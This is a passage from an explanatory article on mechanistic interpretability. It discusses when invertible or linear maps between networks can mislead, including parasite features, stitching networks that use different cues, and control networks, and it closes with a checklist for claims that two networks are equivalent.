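$$(x_1 = x_2 \text{ and } x_3 = x_4) \text{ or } (x_3 = x_4 \text{ and } x_5 = x_6).$$

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes networks trained to use one of two algorithms, so we know which algorithm each network should match. The second algorithm checks whether $x_3 = x_4$ and then whether at least one of $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_5 = x_6$ is true. The two algorithms always give the same answer, so we can't distinguish them by their outputs. With coupling networks as maps, every network matched both algorithms almost perfectly. Restricting the maps to orthogonal ones restored the test's ability to find the right algorithm. With orthogonal maps at the second layer, networks trained on the first algorithm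 scored about 100% for it and 75% for the second, while networks trained on the second scored about 100% for it and 65% for the first.

An orthogonal map will miss a variable that a network stores along a curve, so relying on one assumes that the network has no such variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no example was then known in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such variables. The assumption was reasonable for language models at the time, but most researchers search with linear maps, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that none exist.

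Simple maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions and make them look like one variable. This paper is the main follow-up to the original and shares four authors with it.

One of their examples is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose a language model stores two numbers about a sentence. The first, $g$, is −1 if the subject is a man and 1 if it is a woman, and no later layer uses it. The second, $s$, makes the next verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. All the sentences have singular subjects, so $s = -1$. Now choose the invertible linear map

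$$c_1 = g, \qquad c_2 = s - 2g.$$

A sentence about a man has $(c_1, c_2) = (-1, 1)$. Swapping in $c_1 = 1$ from a sentence about a woman gives $(1, 1)$. Undoing the map gives $s = 1 + 2 = 3$, so the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap gives $s = -5$, so the verb stays singular. These swaps make it look as if the model gives women plural verbs, although it never uses gender to choose the verb.

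Sutter and colleagues produced this effect in a real language model, Pythia-1B. They also found a result that could easily have been mistaken for a discovery. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it stores whether to carry a one. If it does, replacing the stored value for 27 + 64 = 91 with the one from 18 + 11 = 29, which needs no carry, should change the first answer to 81. Orthogonal maps did not reveal such a variable, but adding an unrestricted linear map on just two coordinates made the swaps work well.

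But when Sutter and colleagues deleted those two dimensions from the model's activations, its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This suggests that the model hardly needs the two dimensions to add, even though they can control its answer. The test isn't conclusive, because language models sometimes compensate for a deleted part. Sutter and colleagues also prove that purely orthogonal maps can produce the same illusion, though under stricter conditions.

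### Measuring the map instead

We can also allow complex maps but report how complex they had to be. The training curves for Pythia suggest that this is informative, and we don't have to decide in advance how networks store information. But we still have to decide how much complexity is too much, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* finds no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. It points out that research on probes never settled the same problem.

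Requiring the map to be smooth excludes the lookup table in the theorem, but not $H_2 \circ H_1^{-1}$, which is smooth. Limiting how much the map can stretch distances is stricter. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses such a limit in its definition of a representation, which allows only linear maps that never increase the length of a vector. In the parabola example, the slope of the map from the trained neuron to the untrained one rises from 0.18 at $x = -1$ to about 138 at $x = 1$, so a slope limit of 10 would exclude it.

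A limit on steepness would reject this map for the wrong reason. The slope is steep because the trained neuron is nearly flat at $x = 1$, and mapping it to a second trained neuron that isn't flat there would also give a steep slope. A steep slope means that the two networks stretch the inputs differently, which can result from different tasks or different starting weights.

### Interventions and outputs

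The existence proof doesn't guarantee that interventions carry over from one network to the other, so requiring them to do so is an additional test. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an exact match between a network and an algorithm survives any invertible change of coordinates, as long as we also rewrite the network in the new coordinates. A map $T$ therefore carries the match from network 1 to a rewritten copy of network 1. Network 2, however, has its own later layers. If the two networks' outputs agree, these layers agree with the rewritten ones on activations that real inputs produce, but they may differ on other activations. Swaps often create these other activations, so they can reveal such differences.

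For the same reason, a failed swap is hard to interpret. The two networks might process every real input the same way and differ only on activations that no real input produces. Interventions also require a guess about which variable to swap, and the carry example shows that a successful swap doesn't prove the network uses that variable.

Requiring the two networks' outputs to match makes the comparison depend on the task, but the internal map doesn't help with this check. If $T(H_1(x)) = H_2(x)$ exactly, the stitched network always reproduces network 2's output, whatever network 1 learned. We have to compare the two networks' own outputs, which doesn't require a map. Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the networks use the same method, as the pair of algorithms above illustrates.

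### Networks that rely on different cues

Two networks that reach the same answers from different features of the input may disagree badly on new data, and stitching often fails to detect this. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. In one set of images, each digit always had the same background colour. They trained some networks to rely on shape and others to rely on colour, then stitched them with a trained linear layer between two normalisation steps. On images where shape and colour indicated the same digit, the stitched networks did better than the shape network alone.

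To rule out the possibility that the colour networks had kept some information about shape, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain coloured patches with no digits and stitched it to a network trained on grey digits. The stitched network classified 100% of the patches correctly at every layer they tried, while the digit network alone classified 99.0% of digits correctly. They also replaced the first network with 6,000 noisy copies of each of ten random vectors, and the stitching still worked.

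In these last two tests, the stitch only had to send ten clusters to ten places that the digit network assigns to the right classes. An invertible map fitted to individual activations would have failed, because a red patch contains no information about how someone wrote a particular 3. But such a map might well succeed between two networks that receive the same coloured digits and use different cues. A network that relies on colour can still preserve the digit's shape in its activations, and then the existence proof applies.

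*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the failure to ordinary stitching ignoring a model's *invariances*, the changes to an input that do not affect the model. It proposes a version that accounts for them and can distinguish models that rely on different cues. A simpler precaution is to include inputs with conflicting cues, such as a 3 on the background colour previously paired with 7, which the shape network will classify as 3 and the colour network as 7.

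### Control networks

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights as a control, to measure how much the stitch itself learns. Such a network has learned nothing, so if stitching from it scores 93% and stitching from a trained network scores 95%, most of the score comes from what the stitch learned. The control takes little extra compute because the random network needs no training.

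However, a trained network might do better than an untrained one just because it has learned general features of the inputs, such as edges in images. A network trained on the same inputs with different labels is a stronger control. *Task-dependent clustering in permutation-aligned neural network weights* used this control, with digit names as one set of labels and odd or even as the other. Its main experiment is a good model for a larger study. Krauss and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three image collections, which showed digits, clothes and Japanese characters, giving 135 pairs that shared a collection and 300 that didn't. After they matched up the neurons, the weights were more alike within a collection than between collections, and this difference appeared almost as soon as training began.

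Each of the 30 networks belongs to 29 pairs, so one unusual network affects many comparisons. The study therefore treated the training runs, rather than the 435 pairs, as independent. A study of invertible maps would need to do the same, and to give every control the same family of maps, the same number of matched inputs and the same fitting effort.

Comparing two networks with an invertible map can show that they are more alike than networks trained on other tasks, but not that they are alike in every way that matters.

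### A checklist for claims of equivalence

1. **What does "equivalent" mean?** The networks might share outputs, merged inputs, internal variables or individual neurons. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others.
2. **Which inputs does the claim cover?** Look for inputs on which likely shortcuts give different answers. If there are none, the networks may rely on different cues.
3. **Could the map have failed to exist?** If both sets of neurons embed the inputs, it couldn't. The evidence then has to come from something else, such as the simplicity of the map.
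4. **When did the researchers choose the family of maps?** If they tried more and more flexible maps until one fitted, they should report the scores of the simpler ones. They should also report the steepest slope in each direction.
5. **How new were the test inputs?** New sentences with familiar names are a weaker test than new names.
6. **How did the controls do?** There should be at least one untrained network and one trained on the same inputs with different labels.
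7. **Do the networks' own outputs agree?** A stitched network's accuracy can't answer this.
8. **What happens when someone changes the activations?** Swaps should work in both directions. Deleting the shared coordinates should also damage performance, unless the network can compensate.
9. **How many training runs support the claim?** The best of five runs is much weaker evidence than an average over many, and pairs that share a network don't count as independent.
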